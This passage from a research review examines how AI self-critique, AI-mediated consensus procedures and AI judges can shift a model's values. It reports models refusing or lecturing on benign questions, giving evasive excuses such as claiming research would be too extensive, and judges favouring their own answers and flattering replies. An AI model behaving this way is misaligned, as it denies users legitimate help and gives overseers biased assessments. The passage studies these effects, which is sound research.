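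*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025), a replication study, gives a clear example in which a user remarks that robbing a bank must take nerve and asks who the most effective bank robbers were. The model's first draft lists historical robbers such as John Dillinger. When the model critiques the draft, it finds nothing offensive but objects that the question hints at admiration for crime. In the revision, it drops the history and lectures the user about the seriousness of robbery. Training on many such revisions would teach a model to treat curiosity about a subject as approval of it.

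The critic doesn't always find fault. In the grocery-store example, the second critique called the answer perfect, the third recommended stronger condemnation, and the fourth recommended less talk of the law. Some of these errors would cancel out over many prompts, but a tendency to see harm would not. Bai and colleagues' scores are consistent with such a tendency, since average harmlessness rose and average helpfulness fell with each revision. But the revisions were meant to raise harmlessness, so it is hard to tell from the scores alone where useful correction became overcorrection.

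The effect was more obvious after too much reinforcement learning. Models became overly harsh and added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues responded by rewriting some labelling principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help. Three of the 16 published principles contain such a warning.

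Removing the critique step would probably not remove the unintended tilt in the model's values. Large models that revised their drafts without first criticising them scored almost as high on harmlessness as those that wrote critiques. The revision instruction contains the same principle as the critique instruction, so it can push the answer in the same direction on its own. Critiques improved the scores of small models more.

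### Do models favour their own revisions?

A model that overrates its own work may approve changes that make an answer no better. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models revise their own work for up to ten rounds, keeping a revision only if the model itself gave it a higher score. They measured self-bias as the average gap between a model's expected score for a text, $\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]$, and its true quality, $\theta_i$:

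$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]-\theta_i\right)$$

In Yoruba-to-English translation, GPT-4's bias, measured against a human rater's scores, rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points on a 25-point scale, and Gemini's rose from 9.6 to 17.6. The rater found no measurable improvement in either model's translations. After revising one sentence twice, GPT-4 raised its score from −11 to a perfect 0, but the rater gave both versions −11.

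Some of this growth could occur without favouritism. If a fair judge's scores contain random error, keeping only the revisions that score higher will select some scores that are too high by chance, which raises the average. Either way, the model's own scores stop being a reliable sign of progress. Xu and colleagues tested translation, mathematics and writing texts that contained required words. A model revising an answer to sound fairer might also overrate its revisions, but their results don't establish that it would.

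Constitutional AI avoids some of the effects of self-preference. In the supervised stage, Bai and colleagues kept every revision instead of selecting them by the model's own scores. In the labelling stage, the same model wrote both answers, so a preference for its own writing would not favour either, though a preference for its own opinions still could. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that judges could recognise their own answers without stylistic cues when the answers expressed different opinions.

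Precise criteria do not fully prevent models from favoring their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models check answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. On medical conversations, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that described faults were more prone to the bias than those that described merits, which is a concern for constitutions because critique principles mostly describe faults. But on the medical criteria, some models were stricter with their own answers than with others'.

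Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant self-preference in only two of the 12 judges on simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) used the same kind of task to test whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. A program first confirmed that each proposed edit fixed an error. Models rejected 15.3% of these edits when they had written the draft and 20.4% when they hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 38 of the 39 cases where models rejected an edit to their own draft, they cited a flaw in the edit.

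Their experiment used four mid-tier models and 85 drafts, so it could have missed a small effect. The judges who hadn't written a draft also came from other model families, some much stricter than others. Still, the experiment is fairly good evidence that models don't defend their drafts when the error is plain. On the homelessness question, no program can confirm that removing the camping ban is a correction, so a model's existing opinion can influence the verdict more.

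### Smaller and open models

Zhang repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, using 10,000 revised conversations for SFT and 5,000 preference pairs for DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality scored out of 10, the average fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss came in the second turn of each conversation, where the score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28.

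The final model also sometimes repeated a polite closing sentence over and over. Zhang calls this model collapse and traces it to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. A developer could have seen the emojis and filtered them out, but a slight political lean spread over 10,000 revisions would be much harder to spot.

The bank-robber question shows how evasive answers can also win. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies. In one, it claimed it couldn't answer because the research would be too extensive, and in the other, it discussed the seriousness of bank robbery. Under the principle, GPT-4o had to compare the replies for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias. Neither reply contained any of these, and GPT-4o picked the first. DPO would then train the model to favour that excuse over a preachy but more open answer.

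Instructions can also explicitly call for refusals. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and similar models with a critique prompt that instructed the model to recommend refusing "if necessary". More refusals under such a prompt would be an intended change, at least on dangerous requests.

In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without human helpfulness labels did best at about 250 training steps and then grew evasive, while the model trained with them did not become evasive. By an automatic score, the evasive model improved steadily and was the least harmful of the three models, but crowdworkers, who were told to penalise evasion, rated it worse as training continued.

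Small models don't always lose quality. Kyrychenko and colleagues' models improved slightly on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and a measure of needless caution fell from 0.56 to 0.42 with the full constitution and to 0.39 with the shorter one. The researchers trained the models only on preferences between existing answers and skipped the revisions that had caused Zhang's repetition problem. Neither study measured political stances.

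### How developers use principles now

Anthropic still has models generate and grade training data, and it has widened their role. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude uses the constitution to write material that helps it learn the document, conversations where the document might apply, and answers that fit the document's values. It also ranks possible answers. Anthropic can use all of this to train later versions. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes the new document as a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, though the document keeps some absolute bans, such as on help with biological weapons.

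OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI links the document to its aim of enabling more people to understand and help shape AI. Publishing such a framework also makes it easier for outsiders to tell intended values from side effects.

Other developers may choose different values. The Swiss AI Initiative, for example, aligned its model Apertus with principles based on Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). The same answer about immigration could therefore reflect an intended change in one model and drift in another.

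Anthropic's move from rules to reasoning from principles leaves more to a model's interpretation. Kundu and colleagues' results are a reason to test how models interpret broad principles, although their 2023 models were far less capable than current ones and may have interpreted the principles more crudely. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's constitution* that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and promises to be open about the differences, for example in the system cards it publishes about its models. But comparing Claude's behaviour with the document would not reveal a shift on a question the document doesn't address.

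## Compromise procedures and whose position they favour

A constitution reflects the values of the people who write it. Developers who don't want to choose those values alone can look for a position that several parties accept, and language models now help find one. In some procedures, the parties are real people and a model only drafts the text. In others, copies of a model play all the parties, which is cheaper and lets developers generate as much deliberation data as they want. Real people can reject a compromise that has moved toward the model's default opinion, but simulated parties may accept it because their own positions have shifted the same way.

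### Statements that a group will endorse

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write consensus statements on moral and political questions, with 3,211 participants. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion, and the model drafted 16 candidate statements. A reward model, trained on people's ratings of earlier drafts, predicted how strongly each member would agree with each candidate. A welfare function combined these predictions into one score per candidate, and the system selected the candidate with the highest score. A utilitarian welfare function averages the members' predicted agreement, while a Rawlsian one considers only the member predicted to agree least.

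The researchers also left some members' opinions out of the drafting without telling anyone. The excluded members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statements, so the statements depended on whose opinions were included. The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to how people rated the statements.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built at Google DeepMind, adds a round of criticism. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. A typical session has five participants:

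1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. One model drafts many candidate group statements from the opinions.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show. Under this rule, near-copies of a statement don't split its vote.
5. The participants rank the statements they see, and the same rule picks a winner.
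6. Each participant privately criticises the winner. The model drafts revised statements from the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and the selection repeats.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had been trained and were paid for good statements, but they weren't professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial winning statement 64–68% of the time.

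The groups also became less divided. In one cohort, the share of groups whose members all took the same side of the question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge, so the statements seem to have had an effect beyond exposing members to other views.

### What happened to minority views

Tessler and colleagues placed each text on a line from disagreement to agreement and modelled the group statement's position $s$ as a weighted average of the minority's position and the majority's:

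$$s = w\,m_{\text{minority}} + (1-w)\,m_{\text{majority}}$$

In the first statements, the minority's weight $w$ was 0.29, the same as its average share of the group. After the critiques, it rose to 0.36. With the minority at −1 and the majority at +1, this rise would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28. The positions come from a text encoder whose scores correlated at 0.64 with participants' own ratings, so the weights are approximate.

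Participants' opinions, by contrast, moved more often toward the majority. Of the rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29–32% and the minority in 20–26%. Training a model on the revised statements would therefore give the minority extra weight, while training it on participants' final opinions from the same sessions would give extra weight to the majority.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinions tended to move in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

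The researchers checked whether a slant in the model had caused these shifts. Groups did not move significantly more toward "agree" when their statements leaned further that way than their members' opinions did. The estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which counts against a large influence but is compatible with a modest one. Comparing groups would also hardly reveal a slant that was equally strong in every group's statements.

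### Public votes as a source of values

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for training a model on principles based on people's votes. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, who submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the process and removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

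Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. Each statement $s$ received a group-aware consensus score, the product of the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group $g$ agrees:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 90% of the larger group but only 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. A simple vote would show 73% support, but the score multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, giving 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the number of ideas would match that in Anthropic's existing constitution.

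*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The smaller group can block a statement under this score, which partly answers the objection. But the score protects a minority only if the software has identified it as a group. If 5% of each group object to a principle for the same reason, the score falls only to 0.90.

The cut-off also tends to remove contested principles. A principle about immigration that divided the groups would be dropped, and the model would rely on its own interpretation of the remaining principles instead. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) make the related criticism that the statements with the broadest support are often vague. One of their examples is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities."

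Their alternative, the moral graph, records which values people judge wiser in a given situation. They tested it with 500 Americans and three questions, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when answering, and summarised the result in a "values card". It then wrote stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants voted on whether the person had become wiser. Each majority "yes" became an arrow in the graph. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought it placed their own value fairly.

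The order of the values depends on how the votes are counted. Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm that gives a value more credit for beating a value that has beaten others. Among women who had considered or had abortions, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants voted, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a count of direct votes. The researchers present the rise as a sign that the process brings out expertise.

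GPT-4 had more influence here than a note-taker would, because it was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants therefore voted after reading a case for only one side. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves room for model bias.

### When models play every stakeholder

Simulated stakeholders have to express disagreement as well as resolve it, but current models start with much less disagreement than people do. In DelibSim, the benchmark presented in *Can LLMs deliberate?*, groups of five agents discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, in 1,980 runs with 11 model configurations. Each agent rated a list of considerations and ranked policies before and after the discussion. The agents' discussions scored 2.94 for quality on a four-point scale, compared with 2.98 for people's. But before the discussion, the average distance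 between two agents' answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 between two people's.

The benchmark also measures whether members of a group link reasons to policies in the same way. For every pair of members $i$ and $j$, it compares the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, $\rho(C_i, C_j)$, with the correlation between their policy rankings, $\rho(P_i, P_j)$. With $n_p$ pairs, the Deliberative Reason Index is

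$$DRI = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{i<j}\left|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

Two people can therefore score well on the index while disagreeing about policy, as long as they disagree about the considerations to a similar degree. Discussion raised the index by about 0.10 in human assemblies and by 0.03 in model groups that had explicit instructions on how to deliberate. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports that the gain was largest on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, and that the index fell on begging policy in Uppsala and healthcare reform in Switzerland.

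In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner also tried to supply the missing diversity by giving agents personas based on clusters of real participants' answers. The agents' starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but discussion did not improve the index. So personas can create disagreement, but the agents still don't work through it as people do.

Personas can also misrepresent the opinions of the groups they stand for. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave 640 detailed Korean personas to GPT-6 Sol and asked each one eight policy questions from national surveys. The personas' answers differed from those of the corresponding demographic groups by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas got the direction right only 49 times.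 None of the five other models got more than 51 right. Giving an agent the profile of an older rural woman therefore doesn't ensure that the negotiation includes such women's views.

The same researchers re-ran a 2017 deliberation in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among the panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after they studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of discussion. For each of six models, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real respondents' survey records. Initial support ranged from 29% to 89% across the models, but after the agents read summaries and debated, a majority in every model favoured halting construction. Support among the Qwen 3.8 Flash agents, initially the highest, fell from 89% to 43%.

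Agents that never saw each other's arguments ended within nine points of those that debated, so most of the change did not require discussion. When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming, so misremembering does not explain the result either. The real session was richer, with experts and moderators, but a developer who treated the simulated majority as the public's compromise would have trained on the opposite of what the real panel recommended.

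### An illustration of a shifted compromise

A fair voting rule can't correct for a slide that happens before the vote. In this invented illustration, five stakeholders hold positions on immigration of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, where −2 means closing the border and 2 means opening it. The median is 0. If models play these stakeholders and first move halfway toward a default opinion of +1, a position $x$ becomes

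$$x' = x + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x)$$

| | Positions | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders as assigned | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 4 |
| After moving halfway to +1 | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The median has moved halfway to the default and the range has halved. If everyone voted for the nearer of two drafts, at 0 and 0.5, the original stakeholders would pick 0 and the simulated ones would pick 0.5, each by three votes to two.

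Movement toward the default can also look like good deliberation. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as responsive when it moves closer to the average of the others' previous positions, with more weight for better reasoning. By that test, the agents in the illustration that began at −2, −1 and 2 all responded to the group, although they were only moving toward the default.

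The halfway move is an assumption, and real groups don't always converge. DelibSim's groups spread out slightly during discussion, perhaps because they began so close together. In those groups, the lack of diversity at the start would bias a compromise more than any later movement would.

### Is a compromise neutral?

The outcome of a compromise depends on decisions that someone has to make before the parties meet. This complicates the case for neutrality, which is that a compromise gives every party some weight and doesn't require the developer to take a side. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Palomo Hernández's argument that the optimisation target, the training data and the aggregation method each encode a view of what deliberation is for.

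In the illustration, replacing the stakeholder at 2 with one at −2 would move the median from 0 to −1. The outcome also depends on which drafts are available. If the only choices were 0.5 and 2, the original group would pick 0.5 by four to one, even though its median is 0. A model that writes all the drafts can therefore influence the outcome even when people do all the voting.

The aggregation rule matters most when opinions are lopsided. In a group with positions at −2, 1, 1, 1 and 2, a draft at 1 has the smallest total distance from the members, so a utilitarian rule would select it. A Rawlsian rule would select a draft at 0, which minimises the distance to whichever member is most dissatisfied. Bakker and colleagues found that the rule made little difference, which suggests that such conflicts were rare among their candidates but doesn't show that they would be rare on every topic.

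A right to refuse can change the result as well. If members of the lopsided group could reject any draft more than two points away, the one at −2 would block the draft at 1, and the group would have to settle on 0 or fail to agree. Procedures treat such failures differently:

| Procedure | Whose views | Who writes the options | Who decides | If disagreement remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Participants' | A model | Predicted rankings, then participants | The statement can describe it |
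| Huang and colleagues | Participants' | Participants and researchers | Votes within each opinion group | Divisive principles drop out |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | Participants' | GPT-4, from interviews | Votes on which value is wiser | The graph leaves it open (about 4% of conflicts) |
| Anantaprayoon and colleagues | Assigned personas' | The model in training | An AI judge | The negotiation scores zero |

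*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the Habermas Machine, says that common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". A model trained on such statements would learn to report disagreement, whereas a score of zero for ending in disagreement teaches it to avoid that outcome.

Defenders of these procedures can make a strong case that human votes let researchers check for all of this. Bakker and colleagues could detect the effect of leaving people out because those people were more likely to dissent, and Klingefjord and colleagues could count the same votes in two ways. Researchers can also add a missing draft and ask the participants to vote again. These checks fail if the same model also plays the voters, because its default opinion can affect their votes too.

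Human approval has limits as evidence, though. Flechtner argues that high rankings for the Habermas Machine's statements can't show whether participants reached common ground by reasoning or the model found wording that everyone could tolerate. For value drift, the more practical worry is that people can vote only for the drafts they are shown.

Intermediate designs would keep people involved with less effort. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses the problem that participants in AI-mediated deliberation must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It has AI representatives deliberate for real people, who can inspect and correct the output. This restores a check on the model, as long as people actually review what it produces.

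### Have researchers trained models on compromises?

No published study seems to have trained a model on compromises between simulated stakeholders and then measured how its stance distribution changed. The closest work is the negotiation training by Anantaprayoon and colleagues, which did not measure stances. It used 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that minimises costs and one that maximises quality. GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed and scored the result, so no person checked whether the deals were fair to either side. The instructions also told both negotiators to seek solutions that increased "Collective Agency", so some movement toward that objective was intended.

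Bakker et al. and Tessler et al. each trained models on statements that people had rated highly. Tessler et al. then tested whether their model's statements were slanted relative to the group's opinions. That test doesn't show which positions the model would take if asked for its own view.

Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring drift, although their data came from self-critique under principles that people had voted for. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same, including the random seed. On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of US survey respondents, neither model leaned measurably more towards liberals or conservatives than the other. But the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group than the other model's.

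The researchers think this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. The public's principles put more emphasis on impartiality, so the refusals may be partly intended, but the voters probably didn't intend the model to match everyone's opinions less closely. The experiment had only one training run per constitution, so it can't show whether the difference would recur.

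## Biases added by the AI judge

Even when a debate or negotiation produces a fair range of answers, an AI judge can bias the training data by favoring one side's answers. The judge may share that side's opinion, or the answers may be longer, smoother or closer to the judge's own way of writing. Most research on these biases tests judges on fixed sets of answers, so it doesn't show how training on their verdicts would change a model. The evidence from training comes from models that learned from other models related to the judge, and from models trained directly on a judge's assessments of their answers to mathematics problems.

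### From transcript to reward

Software labels a pair of answers about immigration by giving the judge a prompt with the question, both answers and criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness. The prompt may also include the debate that led to the answers. The judge usually writes a short explanation and then its pick, which the software stores as the chosen answer. In reinforcement learning, the software converts the verdict into a numerical reward instead. For example, an answer that the judge picks six times out of eight can earn a reward of 0.75.

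Taking the majority of repeated verdicts can make labels more stable, but it also amplifies a slight preference in the judge, just as a majority vote among debating copies amplifies a preference they share. If the judge picks the supportive one of two equally good answers 60% of the time, averaging its verdicts keeps the preference at 60%, but a majority vote of eleven verdicts picks that answer about 75% of the time.

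Human raters also have biases, but they don't all share the same ones. Suppose five people label equal shares of 10,000 such pairs, and their biases change their chances of picking the supportive answer by +9, −6, +4, −8 and +2 percentage points. The average change is +0.2 points, which gives the supportive side about 20 extra wins. A single AI judge with a bias of +5 points gives it about 500, because the same bias applies to every pair. Human biases cancel only partly, because raters have some of them in common.

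Skewing a judge's prompts in opposite directions may not cancel its errors. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos after reading a few labelled examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 20–30 points above the human consensus, but an equal skew toward rejection left it near the consensus. Alternating the two prompts would therefore only roughly halve the error.

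### Length, lists and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured preferences for five features that have little to do with an answer's substance: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, the researchers built counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in that feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone it down. Since both versions were rewrites, traces of the rewriting should largely cancel out.

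Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the human majority with four reward models and three AI judges, using two measures:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the model prefers the exaggerated version in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is the same for the human majority. Miscalibration counts every disagreement, including those in opposite directions that cancel out in the skew. If a judge and the human majority each preferred the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs, but not the same 50, miscalibration could be as high as 100% with no difference in skew. The difference between the model's skew and the human skew therefore better measures directional drift.

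The models chose the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases, and their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4%. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often, and lists produced the least miscalibration. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. The AI judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time and the reward models slightly less often than people.

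Some of these preferences may come from the human choices used to train reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Yet people tended to dislike jargon when it was the main difference between two answers. The annotators may have chosen the technical answers for other merits, such as expertise, and the reward models may then have learned to give higher scores to the jargon itself.

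To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labelled as rejected. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones. The average difference in skew between models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

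Miscalibration fell most for vagueness and jargon. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models hadn't overvalued lists or flattery before, so the extra pairs made them penalize both too heavily. A developer would need to know whether a judge overvalues or undervalues each feature before using this method.

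Biases vary between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no preference for length in one of four models, and warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such biases. Some biases have also faded. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that judges from 2026 hardly ever change their verdict when two answers swap places. But they also tested eight typed decision models, which cost far less and return a probability for each option without writing any text, and all eight were sensitive to the order. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

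### Judges that favour familiar writing

Current models still prefer their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers, with the names hidden. A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one, so the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

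$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

Here $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, and $J$ is the number of judges. If the other seven judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, so its bias was only 0.97. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average bias slightly, and removing the grading criteria left it about the same. The models therefore seem to favor something in the text of their own answers, whether or not they are told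 who wrote them.

The same study found that doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher. A longer medical answer may well be more complete, so part of this effect could reflect sound judgement. Physicians had not yet finished ranking the answers, so it is also unclear whether a judge that disagreed with the others was biased or had noticed merits they missed.

AI judges also favor other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models, and no judge was given its own answers. Models got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of their own family than from other judges. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for human verdicts on the same answers. It shrank by 61% when they accounted for how predictable each text was to the judge, which suggests that much of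 it comes from familiarity. Changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

Training can pass this familiarity on to a third model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They used SFT to train a separate copy of a small model, or student, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a student because a related model wrote the student's training data.

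The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate when judged by its own teacher exceeds its average under both judges, as a share of that average. The score for a comparison is the mean of its two students' scores. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, that would mean each won about 62% of the time when judged by its own teacher and 38% when judged by the other teacher. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the teachers and to 2.8% when they were more distant ones. Between GPT-4o and Llama, it was about zero.

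The DPO result is the most relevant to AI labels because the large models only picked the better answer in each pair. The leakage score was 5.2%, so the student may have learned a little of the judge's preferences from the verdicts alone, although Li and colleagues tested this on just one pair of students.

The judges could not recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, leakage between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones, such as writing. It may therefore be a problem in debates about values, though Li and colleagues did not test any.

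### Political and moral leanings

A judge may also prefer one side's conclusion. The reward models that scored left-leaning statements higher could have learned to do so from political examples in their training data. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* tested that explanation by removing explicitly political content and training new reward models only to distinguish true statements from false ones. In 11 of 12 cases, the new models still scored left-leaning statements higher on average.

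An AI judge may inherit biases from the pretrained model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared how reward models ranked words related to different values. Those built on Llama leaned toward agency, which covers goals such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma leaned toward communion, which covers warmth and belonging. The original Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way.

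A judge whose scores are skewed in one political direction can push a model in the other. The judges in *PoliticsBench* scored a balanced control text as somewhat left-leaning, though they still separated it clearly from a left-leaning text (50.1) and a right-leaning one (−62.3). If a developer used these judges to reward neutrality, meaning scores close to zero, training would push the model to the right, because a text that scored zero would be to the right of the one the researchers considered balanced. This is only an illustration, since it rests on one text of each kind.

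*Poli-Bias* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. AI judges looked for national bias in answers about international conflicts, and hiding the countries' names changed their scores only slightly. The judges had to score five specific kinds of bias and support each score with quotations, a narrower task than picking the better of two opinions.

### From a bias of style to a bias of value

A judge with no political opinions can still favour one side if that side's answers tend to have a feature the judge likes. Suppose the two answers in each pair are equally good, one supports immigration and the other opposes it, and exactly one has the feature. Let $p$ be the chance that the judge picks the answer with the feature, and $q$ the share of pairs in which that is the supportive answer. The supportive answer then wins with probability

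$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time and the supportive answer is longer in 80% of pairs, supportive answers win 56% of the time. This tilt is proportional to the judge's bias toward length multiplied by the gap in how often each side's answer is longer, so it disappears if either is zero. Even a strong bias toward long answers creates no political tilt when each side's answer is longer equally often.

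Flattery works the same way, except that the direction of the bias comes from the users' views. Suppose 70% of questions come from people who favour immigration, and the judge picks the answer that agrees with the user 80% of the time. The AI judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests chose the flattering version at roughly that rate. Answers that favour immigration would then win 62% of the time. Raters who picked the agreeable answer half the time would introduce no bias, however one-sided the users' views were.

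The cases below are invented, but each uses a preference that researchers have measured in at least some judges.

| The judge prefers | How this could favour one side |
|---|---|
| Longer answers | Supporters list benefits to hospitals, farms and universities, while opponents make one point about rents |
| Broad claims | Opponents appeal to order and tradition, while supporters cite specific figures |
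| An unemotional tone | Supporters quote refugees' testimony, while opponents discuss budgets |
| The writing of related models | One debater comes from the judge's family and usually takes the same side |

The last case could easily arise when developers mix models to get more varied debates. In the everyday dilemmas described earlier, GPT-4.1 cleared the poster of blame far more often than Claude did. A judge that favored the writing of GPT models would tend to choose the more lenient verdicts, even if it had no bias about blame itself.

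A judge's preference for fluent text could also favour some opinions over others. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour text they find easy to predict, and that they give lower scores to text in languages with little training data. If immigrants argued their case in Somali and their opponents argued theirs in English, the judge could score the immigrants' views lower because of the language. Even when both sides write in English, a judge may find arguments for its own default opinion easier to predict because it would have written something similar. This last point is a conjecture, since predictability also depends on grammar, format and vocabulary.

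None of these studies measured whether one side's answers are longer, more hedged or more fluent in real deliberation data, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effects of several features could also offset each other, for example if one side's answers were longer but more emotional.

### Training against a judge

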